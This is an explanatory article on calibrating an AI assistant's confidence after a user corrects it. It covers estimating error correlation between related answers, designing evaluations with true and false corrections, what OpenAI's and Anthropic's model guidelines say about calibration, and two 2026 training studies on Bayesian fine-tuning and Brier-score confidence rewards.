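The chances of an error are the same in every row, because higher stakes don't make a mistake more likely. If an assistant reports extra doubt because a question is important, its stated confidence becomes harder to use, since a careful user will already have allowed for the stakes. Numerical estimates shouldn't change with the stakes either. An engineer planning Eastfield's water supply might build for 740,000 people because a shortage is much worse than spare capacity, but the best estimate of the population is still 605,000.

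### Estimating the error correlation

A developer can estimate ρ from questions with known answers. The model should answer each one in a separate conversation, so that one mistake can't cause another. The developer then pairs up the answers and counts how often both are wrong.

For example, suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right. If its errors were independent, it would get both answers wrong in 1% of pairs of questions. If it gets both wrong in 2.8% of pairs from the same topic, the correlation between its errors, ρ, is (0.028 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.2, where 0.09 is the share right times the share wrong. With 200 topics and ten questions on each, there are 9,000 such pairs, and both answers are wrong in about 250. The estimate is less precise than you'd expect from that many pairs, because one topic the model knows badly can supply up to 45 of the 250. It's therefore better to add topics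 than more questions on the same topics.

For numerical estimates, the developer can calculate ρ by multiplying the two errors in each pair, averaging the products, and dividing by the average squared error. If the average product is 100 and the average squared error is 200, ρ is 0.5.

The pairs of beliefs can be closely or loosely related. Beliefs about two populations in one country may have a ρ of 0.2, while beliefs about a population and a river in that country may have a ρ of only 0.05. The assistant needs both values to decide how much an error about a population should lower its confidence in a belief about a river.

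Correlations between randomly chosen pairs from different topics will be close to zero almost automatically, because the calculation measures correlation around the model's average accuracy. A weakness that affects everything the model does lowers that average. This isn't a serious problem, because the developer can measure such a weakness in advance and adjust the model's confidence for it, so the assistant doesn't have to infer it from a single correction.

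### Testing whether a model uses it

A good ρ helps only if the model applies it in conversation. To test this, the developer can have a user correct or confirm the model's answer to one question, then ask a second question that is either related or unrelated to the first. Some of the corrections should be false, so the test needs to include first answers that were right. The confirmations control for the effect of the extra text.

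With an accuracy of 90% and a ρ of 0.2 for related questions, confidence in the second answer should be:

| The user's comment on the first answer | Related question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms it, from a source that is always right | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Corrects it, from a source that is always right | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Corrects it, from a source that is right 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.90 |

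If the source is always right, the gap between the confirmed and corrected versions is exactly ρ, whatever the model's accuracy. Here it is 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20, or 20 points. A gap of 5 points would mean that the model spreads the correction too little, and a gap of 40 points would mean that it spreads the correction too far.

A model can't always recognise a false correction, so it shouldn't lose points just for believing a convincing one. But it should consider how reliable the source is and how confident it was in its own answer. The test should therefore score separately whether confidence in the first answer fell by the right amount, given the source, and whether confidence in the second answer fell by ρ times as much. A gullible model that spreads its mistaken belief in the right proportion then loses points only on the first score.

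The second score could be the typical (root mean square) gap between the observed change and the change that ρ predicts, calculated separately for related and unrelated questions. Suppose confidence should fall by 18 points on related questions and not at all on unrelated ones:

| Assistant | Gap on related questions | Gap on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers only the related answers, by 18 points | 0 | 0 |
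| Lowers every answer by 9 points | 9 | 9 |
| Changes nothing | 18 | 0 |

Combining the columns would hide how each assistant does on each kind of question, and the ranking would depend on the mix of questions. With equal numbers of related and unrelated questions, the assistant that doubts everything gets 9 and the one that changes nothing gets 12.7. With nine unrelated questions for every related one, they get 9 and 5.7.

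The same design works for numbers, where the second estimate should move ρ times as far as the first. The developer should get ρ from questions that aren't in the test. The developer should also grade the second answers, because errors left in a conversation can make later answers worse.

Detecting a small effect takes many conversations. If stated confidence varies by about 20 points between conversations, running 100 of each version would give a difference with a standard error of about 3 points. That is enough to detect a ρ of 0.2 but not 0.02.

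### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

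KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the Spec's new section on human oversight requires the model to make errors and risks visible. The model also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). When a user is about to make a bad decision, the model should point out what they may have overlooked but leave the choice to them (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A mistaken correction is a kind of false premise, and an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

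Neither Newsroom America nor Constantin mentions a rule for answers related to a mistaken one. The closest thing in Mowshowitz's account is the new guidance on context, under which the model should learn from a user's history without overgeneralising. But that guidance is about what people want, so it doesn't cover what an error about one city implies about another.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated, which includes admitting uncertainty and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to be willing to disagree with experts when it has good reason, and to take responsibility for its mistakes without harsh self-criticism. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes one reason for the emphasis on honesty, that people need to be able to trust what AIs say about themselves and the world.

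An assistant should also be calibrated about related answers, so the reply that retracted every figure and river and the reply that changed only Northport both fail. But the constitution sets a general aim and has no rule for how far one correction should spread.

OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. In March 2026 it introduced tests to measure how closely they follow it. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe these tests in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. A test with corrections, confirmations and related questions would fit well with these.

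### Training on an ideal Bayesian's guesses

Two papers from October 2026 suggest how training might help. The first, *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), concerns fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user preferred. It has to infer the fixed weights the user gives to price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

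One version of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, was fine-tuned on the flights that users preferred. Another was fine-tuned on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian, including the wrong ones it made when it had seen too few choices. The second version agreed with the ideal Bayesian 84% of the time, and the first 69%. Without fine-tuning, the model did little better than chance (33%).

A model reasons better after learning from the ideal Bayesian's answers, even though some are wrong, because those answers always reflect the evidence so far. A true answer can be one that this evidence made unlikely, so a model trained on it learns little about how sure it should have been. Uncertainty in the Bayesian-trained model's recommendations also followed the ideal Bayesian's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.30.

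Tsvilodub and colleagues then read each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and calculated the best recommendation from those beliefs. This raised agreement to 86% for the Bayesian-trained model, only two points more than it achieved on its own, and to 78% for the other model. So the Bayesian-trained model already used its beliefs well, and most of its remaining errors seem to come from the beliefs themselves.

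A developer could apply the same idea to corrections by generating lists of estimates with a known shared bias, correcting one item, and training a language model on the revisions calculated from the shared-bias model. Whether this would work is unknown. The experiments covered one task and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the users' preferences never changed. Both fine-tuned models also agreed with the ideal Bayesian less often when three of the user's choices were random, which suggests that the training may work less well when corrections are unreliable.

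### Training confidence on outcomes

The second method rewards a model for accurate confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to do household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At every step, the model output a probability that it would eventually complete the task. The main reward for its confidence was 1 minus the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, as in the Brier score. On average, this reward is highest when the model outputs the true probability.

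The average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this drop came from the model learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. A constant confidence of 5.7% would have left almost no gap, even though it would not distinguish one task from another.

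But the trained model also got better at predicting early on whether it would succeed. About 20% of all attempts succeeded. Among the 10% of early steps where the model was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% afterwards. Hathidara found that the model had learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail. It didn't get better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although a model trained on text adventures did improve at this in its first few steps. The training didn't make the model noticeably worse at the chores.

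Knowing which subjects it is weak on would be a good start for an assistant that has just been corrected, because the right response to an error depends on how accurate the assistant was before it. The training included no corrections from users, but the same reward could be used with them. If a conversation already contained a correction, the model would score best by giving it the right weight when stating its confidence in a related answer. The training conversations would also need unrelated questions, so that the model doesn't learn to doubt everything. They would need false corrections about as often as real users make them, because a model that sees only true corrections will learn to believe every correction.
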